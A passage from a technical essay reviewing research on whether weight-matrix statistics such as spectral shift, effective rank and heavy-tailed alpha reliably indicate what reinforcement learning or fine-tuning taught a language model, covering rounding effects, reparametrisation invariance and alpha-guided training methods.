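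There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, but testing them takes little compute. Such a rotation doesn't change the product of each head's output projection and value projection. If these products in Qwen3-VL closely match those in Qwen3-4B-Base, the supposed deep change is mostly a change of coordinates. If they don't, comparing the layers with those in other public Qwen3 checkpoints might show where the layers came from.

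### Better reasoning with almost the same spectrum

Reinforcement learning is a more direct test, because it can make a model much better at reasoning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct. They compared public models before and after this training, and before and after supervised fine-tuning.

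They measured how far the singular values of each matrix had moved,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sigma_i(W_1) - \sigma_i(W_0)\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i(W_0)^2}},$$

and how far its strongest directions had rotated. After reinforcement learning, the singular values were almost identical to those of the original model and the directions had barely turned. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The contrast appeared in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. Spectra also stayed nearly the same in models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to search the web, use tools or follow instructions.

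The most useful comparison is between two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. They did about equally well on mathematics, even though their spectra changed by very different amounts. Zhu and colleagues also cite several studies in which reinforcement learning transferred better to new tasks than supervised fine-tuning did. If that is true of these two copies, the one trained with reinforcement learning learned more broadly even though its spectrum changed less, which is the opposite of what Zou and colleagues' reading of spectral inertness would suggest.

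Zhu and colleagues didn't compute effective rank, but matrices with nearly identical spectra should have nearly the same effective rank. But their measure gives most weight to the large singular values, so it could miss a small drift shared by many small ones.

A flat spectrum is also partly a matter of arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues use a standard theorem which implies that

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sigma_i(W_1) - \sigma_i(W_0)\right)^2} \le \|W_1 - W_0\|_F.$$

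Dividing both sides by $\|W_0\|_F$ shows that the spectral shift cannot exceed the relative weight change. If training changes a matrix by 1%, its spectrum can shift by at most 1%, whatever the model has learned. A small update therefore guarantees a small spectral shift, so the small shift is not separate evidence of shallow learning.

Why are the updates small? In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, and each step changes the probabilities of those answers only slightly. Let $K$ be the largest change allowed in one step, measured by KL divergence, which describes how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Zhu and colleagues show that, for small steps, the weight change in any one matrix is bounded by about

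$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sensitive the model's outputs are, at a minimum, to the directions in which the weights move. This limits one step, and thousands of steps could still add up to a large change. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second claim, that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates away from the strongest directions of each matrix.

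To test this, they ran reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights while allowing only half of the weights in its matrices to change. After 320 steps, the model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics tests when only the half most closely tied to the strongest directions could change, 55.4% when only the other half could change, and 57.4% when all the weights could change. The order was the same after 500 steps. The gap between the two halves is small, and the researchers report no repeated runs, but the result suggests that most of the useful learning happens outside the strongest directions.

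They also tried PiSSA, a version of low-rank adaptation that starts from a matrix's strongest directions. It gave no clear improvement over the ordinary version, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. So in these tests, pushing the model towards larger spectral changes didn't help it learn.

### Small updates and 16-bit numbers

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged began in May 2025 with *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues. The paper compared public checkpoints from before and after training. It found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more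 than 8,000 steps.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, but froze every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better. On a set of mathematics problems, one scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for its original. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small part of the network.

The way computers store weights explains some of this. Many public checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the numbers it can represent are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.00012. The next value above 0.02002 is 0.02014, so a weight stored as 0.02002 must increase by more than half that gap, about 0.00006, before the stored number changes.

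Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, and their optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly that amount per update. The weight would need about 60 updates in the same direction before a change became visible. If training moves it by 0.00005 in total, the checkpoint shows no change. But near 0.0002 the possible values are less than 0.000001 apart, so the same movement would move a weight of that size past about 50 of them. Rounding therefore hides updates to large weights much more often than to small ones.

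Whether the small steps are lost depends on the training software. If it keeps a more precise working copy of the weights, the steps add up there, and rounding hides them only in the saved file.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, although performance didn't improve. Rounding had therefore probably hidden updates to many of the weights that seemed unchanged. But Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding fully explains the sparsity, because the hidden updates are consistently smaller in some parts of a matrix than in others.

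Zhu and colleagues also object to how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights. The earlier study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. This rule affects only small weights, because above about 0.002 the gaps between stored values are larger than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues instead counted every change in the stored value. They found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The two studies looked at different models, so the counting rule may not explain all of the difference between their results, but reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning when every change was counted.

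Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the updates have over 99% of the maximum possible rank, and infer that the changed weights span almost every direction available to the matrix. However, changes scattered over a matrix almost always have full rank, even if they come only from random rounding. The effective rank of the updates would better measure how many directions matter.

Their explanation for the small updates is more convincing. They think the main cause is training on text that the model was already likely to write. About 91% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers, filtered to keep only suitable ones. After training on unfamiliar text with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, only about 7% stayed the same. Removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference.

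This fits Zhu and colleagues' argument, because a model that learns from its own answers changes its output probabilities only a little at each step, with or without an explicit penalty. It also means the size of an update depends heavily on how familiar the training text is. A model can learn a lot from text that resembles its own writing, for instance by making its rare correct solutions more common, while its weights hardly move. Whether smaller movement also means less forgetting is a separate question.

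### Where the updates land

If the pattern of changed weights reflected what a model was learning, different training data should change different weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one.

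This overlap averaged 0.58 in the query projection of the layer examined, while chance would give 0.43. The other six kinds of matrix gave similar results. If two runs change the same number of weights, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows or columns, and the stripes appeared in the same places from run to run.

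The starting model clearly influences where updates land. But Zhu and colleagues' claim that the pattern is largely independent of the data is stronger than these numbers support. About a quarter of the weights that changed in one run didn't change in another, and some of that difference could come from the data.

They then tested whether the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the value and output projections so that the model's outputs stayed the same. In another layer, they also reordered the attention heads. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in these two layers and stayed high in the others.

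Zhu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates, but the test doesn't isolate which part of the structure is responsible. A rotation keeps the singular values but changes which individual weights are large or small, and changes to small weights show up more easily in 16-bit storage. Zhu and colleagues found that visible updates fall on small weights more often than by chance.

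Whatever the mechanism, the rotated model began with exactly the same abilities as the original, but reinforcement learning changed a different set of weights. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the network. Two models could learn the same thing even if the weights that changed in each overlap no more than expected by chance.

### Do the last layers change most?

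Learning can also be shallow in the sense that it affects only the last few layers. Developers often assume that fine-tuning works this way, and some freeze the early layers to save computation. The later layers usually change more, but that may be because they are closer to the output, where training measures the error, and so receive larger updates.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with about 110 million to 6.9 billion weights. Billa ran the same 290 texts through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths, after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, as measured by the slope of a line through the seven values.

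As a control, Billa then repeated some of the runs and, after every training step, rescaled each layer's update to exactly 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. If larger updates were the only reason later layers change more, the slope should disappear.

With this control, the slope stayed positive in 13 of 20 combinations of model and training task, though in one of the 13 it was almost zero. The result depended partly on how a model's layers are built. In a sequential layer, the MLP works on the output of attention, while in a parallel layer both work on the same input. These are the slopes for ordinary next-token training:

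| Model | Type of layer | Ordinary updates | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In Pythia-160M, unequal updates could explain the entire slope. In OPT and GPT-2, the slope became steeper once the updates were equal. This difference between the two designs didn't hold at larger sizes. With equal updates, the parallel model, Pythia-1.4B, had a steeper slope (0.27) than OPT-1.3B (0.10).

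The slope disappeared most often for contrastive tasks, which train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same text. Billa suggests the control itself may be the cause. In these tasks, the early layers normally receive almost no useful signal, so scaling up their updates mostly amplifies noise.

A positive slope under the control still doesn't prove that the later layers learned more. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so changes in the activations can build up with depth even if every layer contributes equally. Billa also points out that equal changes in the weights can have different effects on what the model does. The experiments with equal updates cover only a few models and don't include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

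They do show that an update profile reveals little by itself. Under the control, every layer's weights moved by the same relative amount at each training step, so Pythia-160M and OPT-125M had equally flat profiles. Yet activations changed about equally at all depths in Pythia and changed more towards the output in OPT.

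## Can a model behave the same while its weight statistics change?

The reverse of Billa's result is also possible, because a reparametrisation changes a network's weights but not its outputs. If the reparametrisation also changes a weight statistic, a new value of that statistic doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned anything.

### Rescaling two layers

This objection comes from a debate about flat minima. Networks that do well on new data often finish training in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Some researchers proposed that this flatness explains why they do well. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) replied in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can make a minimum much sharper without changing what the network computes.

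Their method works for networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling its input doubles its output, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(bz) = b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $b$. Now multiply one layer's weights by $b$ and divide the next layer's by $b$:

$$\tfrac{1}{b}W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bW_1x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

Changing a network's weights can alter the flatness of its loss without changing its outputs. In a network with only two positive weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, the output for positive inputs depends only on the product $w_1w_2$. At a minimum, the steepest curvature of the loss is $h(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, where $h$ is the curvature with respect to the product. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 keeps the product at 1 but raises the steepest curvature from $2h$ to about $100h$.

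Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has equivalent minima whose steepest curvature is as large as one likes. They found similar problems with two other definitions of flatness, though not with a version of sharpness measured along randomly chosen directions. They argued that flatness can't explain good generalisation until someone specifies how the network is parametrised, but they didn't deny that the minima found in practice tend to be flatter when a network generalises well. Researchers still disagree about flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

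However, the two versions of the small network respond differently to further training. One step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the same learning rate changes the second version's product about 50 times as much. Random noise in the weights also damages the second version more. A measure that changes under rescaling therefore can't describe the model's present outputs, but it may still help predict what fine-tuning will do. So the objection doesn't undermine Watts and colleagues' finding that flatter pretraining reduces forgetting.

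### Which statistics survive?

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies the same argument to weight statistics. Multiplying a matrix by $b$ multiplies its singular values by $b$ and the eigenvalues used to fit alpha by $b^2$, so its norms can take any positive value. Alpha doesn't change, because its formula contains only the ratios $\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min}$. Effective rank and stable rank don't change either.

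Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging the norms over the two layers doesn't cancel the effect of rescaling. This is true of plain norms but not of log norms, which they also list. Rescaling raises one layer's log norm by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so the average stays the same.

Measures of how far the weights moved are misleading here. If $b = 2$, the first layer's relative weight change is 100%, even though its correlation with the original is 1 and its delta effective rank is 0.

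Alpha and the ranks survive only because every weight in a layer is multiplied by the same number. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit can have its own factor, and unequal factors change the ratios between singular values. Many language models have the same freedom in their MLPs. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, works it out for SwiGLU, the common design with gate, up and down projections:

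$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying row $j$ of the up projection by a positive number and dividing column $j$ of the down projection by the same number doesn't change the output. Zou and colleagues use SwiGLU in their controlled runs and plot delta effective rank, their main measure of the effects of data, for the up projection. This rescaling can therefore change their measure without changing the output.

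### The free choice inside attention

Attention allows even more freedom. An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_t$ by the value projection $V$, adds up the results using attention weights $a_t$, and multiplies the sum by the output projection $O$. Now replace $V$ with $AV$ and $O$ with $OA^{-1}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix:

$$OA^{-1}\sum_t a_t\,AV x_t = O\sum_t a_t\,V x_t.$$

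The attention weights come from the query and key projections, so they stay the same, and so does the output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a lemma and concludes that the output of attention can identify only the product of the value and output projections, not each one separately. The projections can still be changed this way when several query heads share one value head, as they do in Zou and colleagues' models. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) covers that case and notes that rounding can make the outputs differ slightly when the new weights are stored at limited precision.

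For a small example, let $V$ and $O$ both be the two-by-two identity matrix and let $A = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the value projection | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.0001 |
| Relative weight change | – | 640% |
| Change in the outputs | – | none |

The output projection is now $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, which restores the direction that $A$ shrank. Anyone who looked only at the value projection would miss this and conclude that it had lost one of its two directions.

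Alpha can also change while the model behaves the same. Suppose a head's value projection has independent rows and singular value decomposition $V = PSQ^\top$, where $S$ contains the singular values. For any diagonal matrix $T$ of positive numbers, choosing $A = TS^{-1}P^\top$ gives $AV = TQ^\top$, whose singular values are the entries of $T$. The head can therefore have any positive singular values, and so almost any alpha. A real value projection stacks several heads, each with its own $A$, which leaves slightly less freedom over the whole matrix, but still a great deal.

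This matters because Zou and colleagues found alpha most sensitive to the training data in the value projection. The rotation test by Zhu and colleagues used the same freedom, but only with rotations, which don't change singular values.

Fewer changes to the query and key projections preserve a model's behavior if the model encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Kim notes that multiplying a head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number still works. Using different numbers for different heads changes the spectrum of the full matrix.

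### Does training settle the choice?

Developers usually apply weight decay, which favours choices of $A$ that give smaller weights. The differences can be large. In the example above, the squared entries of the two projections add up to 4 before the change and about 200 after it.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out what this preference does when the training loss includes a penalty on $\|V\|_F^2 + \|O\|_F^2$. One can see the result by trying a small change, $A = I + \varepsilon X$. The model's outputs don't change, but the penalised sum changes by about

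$$2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}\big[X(VV^\top - O^\top O)\big].$$

If training has reached a point where no small change helps, this must be zero for every $X$, so $VV^\top = O^\top O$. The two projections then have the same singular values, which are the square roots of the singular values of their product $OV$. The only remaining freedom is a rotation, which affects neither alpha nor the ranks. At such a point, the value projection's spectrum does depend only on what the head computes.

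Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so this result isn't guaranteed for them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it still holds approximately. In a two-layer transformer trained with AdamW, the difference between $VV^\top$ and $O^\top O$ shrank towards zero, and faster with stronger weight decay. In Llama 2 7B, most rows of the value projection were close in length to the matching columns of the output projection.

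Kim also compared the total norms of paired projections in eight public models that process text or images. The scaling needed to balance each pair was between 0.837 and 1.077, so the ratio of the two norms was between about 0.70 and 1.16. Kim takes this as a sign that the coordinates of real models are already arbitrary, but the imbalance is mild. However, total norms can hide a large imbalance. In the example above, the projections after the change are $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, which have equal total norms. Comparing individual rows and columns, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would detect this imbalance.

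So comparisons between models trained with the same recipe may well be sound. Zou and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, and conditions A, C and D also shared a learning rate schedule. Condition B is harder to compare, because in AdamW the learning rate also controls how fast weight decay works. Decay alone would shrink an existing imbalance by a factor of

$$\exp\Big(-2\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big),$$

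where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Under condition A's schedule, about 32% of an imbalance would remain at step 20,000 and 9% at the end. If B kept A's peak learning rate throughout, only about 1% would remain at the end. These are rough figures, since the training updates can create new imbalances, but they suggest that the learning rate could affect the value projection's spectrum without affecting what the head computes.

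Weight decay can also change the rank of the product itself. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights and found that stronger decay in the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of both the value-output and query-key products. Yet the models predicted text about equally well. With MLP decay at 0.1, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed between 11.67 and 11.72 as attention decay rose from 0 to 0.25. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, however, found that the value-output product in a model with about a billion weights stayed close to full rank even with a decay of 1.0.

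Training settings other than weight decay could also matter. *Position* (2025) tested many measures meant to explain why networks generalise, changing one training setting at a time while keeping the data and architecture fixed. Small changes that barely affected the network could reverse a measure's trend.

Developers may also undo the balance when they process a model after training. Kim points out that some tools for storing weights at lower precision first rescale adjacent layers, and that a compression method called SliceGPT rotates the model's internal vectors before deleting parts of the matrices. The rescaling or rotation itself doesn't change the outputs, so anyone comparing weight statistics across released models would need to know whether a developer had used such a tool.

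### Resetting one layer at a time

Rescaling a whole layer uniformly can't change alpha, so Mason-Williams and colleagues turned to experiments. They rely on an observation by Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, that some layers of a trained network are "robust" and others "critical". Resetting a robust layer to its weights from before training has little effect on performance, but resetting a critical layer ruins the network.

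They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had six weight matrices, and average test accuracy was 96.8%. They then changed one matrix at a time, either resetting it to its own starting weights or randomising it with new numbers drawn from the same distribution. These are the results of resetting:

| Matrix reset | Change in accuracy (points) | Test images given the same answer as before |
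|---|---|---|
| First | −39.9 | 57% |
| Second | −6.3 | 92% |
| Third | −1.9 | 96% |
| Fourth | −1.4 | 97% |
| Fifth | −1.7 | 96% |
| Sixth | −7.0 | 91% |

Randomising any of the six lowered accuracy by about 87 points, to chance level. Before these changes, the average alpha of each matrix was between 3.8 and 4.8. Afterwards, the alphas varied widely and were mostly above 6, whether or not the network still worked. The average correlation between alpha and accuracy was −0.05.

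A reset preserves behaviour only roughly, even in the most robust layers. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth matrix raised the test loss by 0.30 to 0.36, which means the geometric mean of the probability the network gave to the correct digit fell by about 26 to 30%. The network usually chose the same digit, but with much less confidence. A reset therefore isn't a reparametrisation by the strict definition, and the exact calculation for attention is a cleaner counterexample.

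The near-zero correlation also makes sense because the starting weights and the new random weights come from the same distribution, so no statistic of that one matrix could have distinguished them. They differ in how well they fit the other layers, which trained alongside the starting weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a measure that detects this difference, which is how often a unit activates in the original layer but not the changed one, or the reverse. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.78, but computing it requires test images and the original layer.

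One can also argue that alpha was correct. A high alpha is supposed to mean that a layer is undertrained, and a newly reset layer is as undertrained as a layer can be. But inferring a poor model from an undertrained layer is a mistake, since the network may not need that layer. Zou and colleagues make this inference when they treat unusual alphas in a few value projections as a sign of how broadly the whole model has learned.

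A separate test is evidence against using alpha even to describe single layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices, the size used in their network, and 16.6% had an alpha between 2 and 6. About one in six untrained layers of that size would therefore pass as well trained. For 768 by 768 matrices, the share was 8%.

### The same test on larger models

They then randomised layers in public models, using ten random versions of each matrix, except in Pythia-1B, where they used one. The transformers still performed surprisingly well. In this table, the attention input matrix produces the queries, keys and values, and each accuracy is averaged over all matrices of the given type. For the three language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

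| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | One attention input matrix randomised | One MLP input matrix randomised | Average alpha, unchanged | Alpha of the randomised attention matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 79.1% | 77.8% | 52.8% | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 41.8% | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 32.2% | 4.8 | 33.6 |

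ResNet34, an older type of image network, was much more fragile. Randomising the first convolution in one of its blocks cut its accuracy from 73.3% to an average of 2.5%.

The correlation between alpha and accuracy was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for the ViT and GPT-2, and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. For Pythia-1B, Mason-Williams and colleagues give separate figures for each type of matrix, which range more widely, from −0.67 to 0.12. Each figure seems to be based on only 16 matrices, so it is imprecise. The researchers also reset Pythia's matrices to their publicly available starting weights and describe its accuracy as typically preserved. This description is generous, since resetting one attention input matrix lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points and resetting one MLP input matrix lowered it by about 14.

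GPT-2 Large, which lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, is the clearest example of a model that works with a very unusual layer. But the result is weak evidence about alpha averaged over the whole model, because the model has 145 matrices and raising one alpha from 4 to 23 raises the average by only about 0.13. Average alpha and accuracy both stayed nearly the same, as one would hope if average alpha tracks accuracy.

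Some randomised matrices landed between 2 and 6 by chance, which makes it possible to check whether those did less harm. The results went both ways. In the ViT, accuracy stayed within 10% of the original for all 12 matrices in the range and for 84% of those outside it. In GPT-2 Large, it did so for 7 of the 8 inside and for 97% of those outside. In ResNet34, none of the 25 matrices in the range kept that much accuracy, and neither did 98% of the rest. (The paper presents these shares as alpha's true and false positive rates, but the counts add up only if one swaps the roles of alpha and accuracy.)

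Mason-Williams and colleagues also question whether the eigenvalues follow a power law. For the digit networks, three other curves usually fitted significantly better than a power law. For GPT-2 Large, their test couldn't distinguish a power law from a log-normal curve in any of the 145 matrices. Alpha could still be a useful summary even if the power law is wrong, but its value would then depend more on where the fitting software starts the tail.

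### Training with alpha held fixed

Changing a finished network doesn't show whether training needs a particular alpha, so Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed alpha during training. They wrote each weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions. They chose singular values that gave the alpha they wanted, froze them, and trained only the directions. Ten networks had alphas between 2 and 6, ten between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20.

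Accuracy did not differ by a statistically meaningful amount between the three groups. But all the networks did worse than ordinary ones, and the group with alphas of 18 to 20 averaged only 90.2%. Plain logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, reaches about 92% on these digits. The experiment therefore shows that alpha made little difference among networks whose accuracy the frozen singular values had already lowered, not that a good network can have any alpha.

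In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers set all the singular values to 1 at the start of training and varied which parts of the network could change.

| Parts that could change | Final accuracy | Final average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| Directions only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The alpha of about 100,000 is meaningless because the singular values are all equal, leaving no tail to fit. The last row matters more because those networks trained freely and reached slightly higher accuracy than the 100 ordinary ones, yet their average alpha ended far outside the range of 2 to 6. At least on this easy task, a network can be well trained without an alpha in that range.

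Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that most of the learning happens in the directions and that training the singular values helps only marginally. The first claim is well supported. But training the singular values too cut the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, which is a large improvement at this level of accuracy.

The starting weights may partly explain why most good models have alphas between 2 and 6. In another set of runs, they varied alpha at the start and found that networks with a higher initial alpha tended to finish with a higher one. Networks that started above 6 learned well, and their alphas fell towards the range during training. Those that started between about 1 and 3 didn't learn. So both the usual starting weights and training seem to lead to alphas in this range. The fall in alpha during training fits one part of Martin and Mahoney's theory, that training makes the tail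 heavier. The influence of the starting weights is less of a problem for Zou and colleagues' four runs, where those weights were set by the same method, than for their comparison of models from different companies.

### Statistics that don't depend on the choice

For attention, a simple way to avoid the problem is to compute the spectrum of each head's product $OV$ instead of the value projection alone, since $(OA^{-1})(AV) = OV$. In the two-by-two example, the product has an effective rank of 2 before and after the change. Kim makes the same point about query and key projections, and argues that a number computed from one projection describes how the head is written down rather than the head itself. Zou and colleagues could recompute their results this way from their saved checkpoints, without further training. If condition D's value-output products looked as unusual as its value projections,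 the choice of $A$ could no longer explain the difference.

In an MLP, a nonlinear function acts between the gate and down projections, so their weights cannot be combined into a single matrix product. Researchers could instead rescale each hidden channel so that its row in the up projection and its column in the down projection have the same length, then compute the statistics. This removes the free choice of scale, but not every reparametrisation.

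Kim tested a similar kind of balancing on a different problem, choosing which attention heads to remove from a model. One common method removes the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim made two equivalent versions of ELECTRA, a small language model, and used this method to remove 22 heads from each. The two selections differed in only four heads, but afterward one version judged whether film reviews were positive with 50.9% accuracy and the other with 94.8%. When Kim balanced the paired projections first, the method removed the same heads from both versions of every model tested.

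Researchers have also developed invariant measures of flatness in response to Dinh and colleagues. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one, and Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend two others, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. These measures depend on how the loss or the outputs change when the weights change, so computing them requires data.

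A measure that is the same for equivalent models can still be a poor guide. In Kim's tests, balancing ensured that equivalent models lost the same heads, but removing those heads could still reduce accuracy. A spectrum computed from value-output products would also need to be tested against what models can do.

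## Are weight statistics harder to game than scores?

Zou and colleagues trust weight statistics over benchmark scores because the statistics are "difficult to optimize directly". This could mean that hardly anyone currently tries to improve them, that improving them would be technically hard, or that nobody could improve them without making the model learn something real.

Weight statistics would stay trustworthy under pressure only if improving them required real learning. Neglect protects them only until customers or regulators start asking for them, which is how Goodhart's law usually takes hold. Technical obstacles last only until someone writes better software. But if the only way to bring a layer's alpha into the 2 to 6 range were to train the layer on good data until it had learned from it, pressure to improve alpha would do no harm, because developers would have to build a better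 model.

### Alpha as a guide for training

Some researchers already use these statistics to guide training. Mason-Williams and colleagues list methods that use them to decide when to stop training, which layers to prune and which to fine-tune. Other methods use them to set learning rates and weight decay.

TempBalance, a method for setting learning rates, comes from Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*. Martin and Mahoney are among the co-authors. They take a high alpha as a sign that a layer has learned too little compared with the others. After each pass through the training data, they compute every layer's alpha and give layer $i$ the learning rate

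$$\eta_i = \eta\left[s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{\alpha_i - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the base rate and $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest alphas in the network. Values of about 0.5 for $s_1$ and 1.5 for $s_2$ usually worked best. If three layers have alphas of 2, 4 and 6, they learn at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the base rate. In the main image classification tests, each with five random seeds, TempBalance always gave higher test accuracy than a single rate for all layers. For one common network, computing the alphas added about 6% to the training time.

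*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to weight decay in language models. Every 500 steps, it gives more decay to matrices with a high alpha and less to those with a low one. In ordinary training, the query and key projections tend to have lower alphas than the MLP matrices, and AlphaDecay narrows this gap.

A third method changes the optimiser. Muon, which Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to about 1 before using it as an update. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HTMuon* that this gives noisy directions too much influence and makes the tails of the weight spectra lighter. They instead raise each singular value to a power $p$, usually 0.125. If the averaged gradient has singular values of 100 and 1, Muon turns both into about 1, while HTMuon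 turns them into about 1.8 and 1.

The power $p$ controls the alpha of the update. Suppose the $k$-th singular value of the averaged gradient is proportional to $k^{-s}$. The $k$-th eigenvalue of the update is then proportional to $k^{-2sp}$, so the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(2sp)}$. Their density therefore follows a power law with exponent

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{2sp}.$$

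With $s = 1$, HTMuon's update has an alpha of 5. As $p$ approaches zero, which is Muon's setting, alpha grows without limit. The alpha of the weights is harder to predict than that of a single update, but most layers of the LLaMA and ResNet models that Pang and colleagues examined ended with a lower alpha under HTMuon than under Muon, as intended.

Both AlphaDecay and HTMuon also lowered perplexity, where lower is better:

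| Weights in the LLaMA model | Same decay everywhere | AlphaDecay | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.39 | 31.56 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 22.99 | 22.55 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.74 | 16.66 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

The two papers used different training setups, so AlphaDecay's results aren't comparable with HTMuon's. The two decay columns show the best result from three base rates. He et al. also repeated runs with six seeds at a perplexity of about 23, and the gain was much larger than the variation between seeds. The gains were small at 350 million weights, especially for HTMuon. At 1 billion weights, the HTMuon model averaged 41.1% on seven common-sense reasoning tests, and the Muon model averaged 40.0%.

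Developers can put a statistic directly into the loss. In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) added a penalty on either the stable rank or alpha multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Both are differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce them. An image network scored 92.65% without a penalty, 93.19% with the stable rank penalty and 93.04% with the alpha penalty. Plain weight decay did about as well, at 93.15%.

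Optimising these statistics is therefore not very hard, though there are some practical difficulties. Zhou and colleagues found that training became unstable when they searched for the start of the tail each time, as WeightWatcher does. They solved this by always fitting the largest half of the eigenvalues.

### Do the gains show that a better alpha requires learning?

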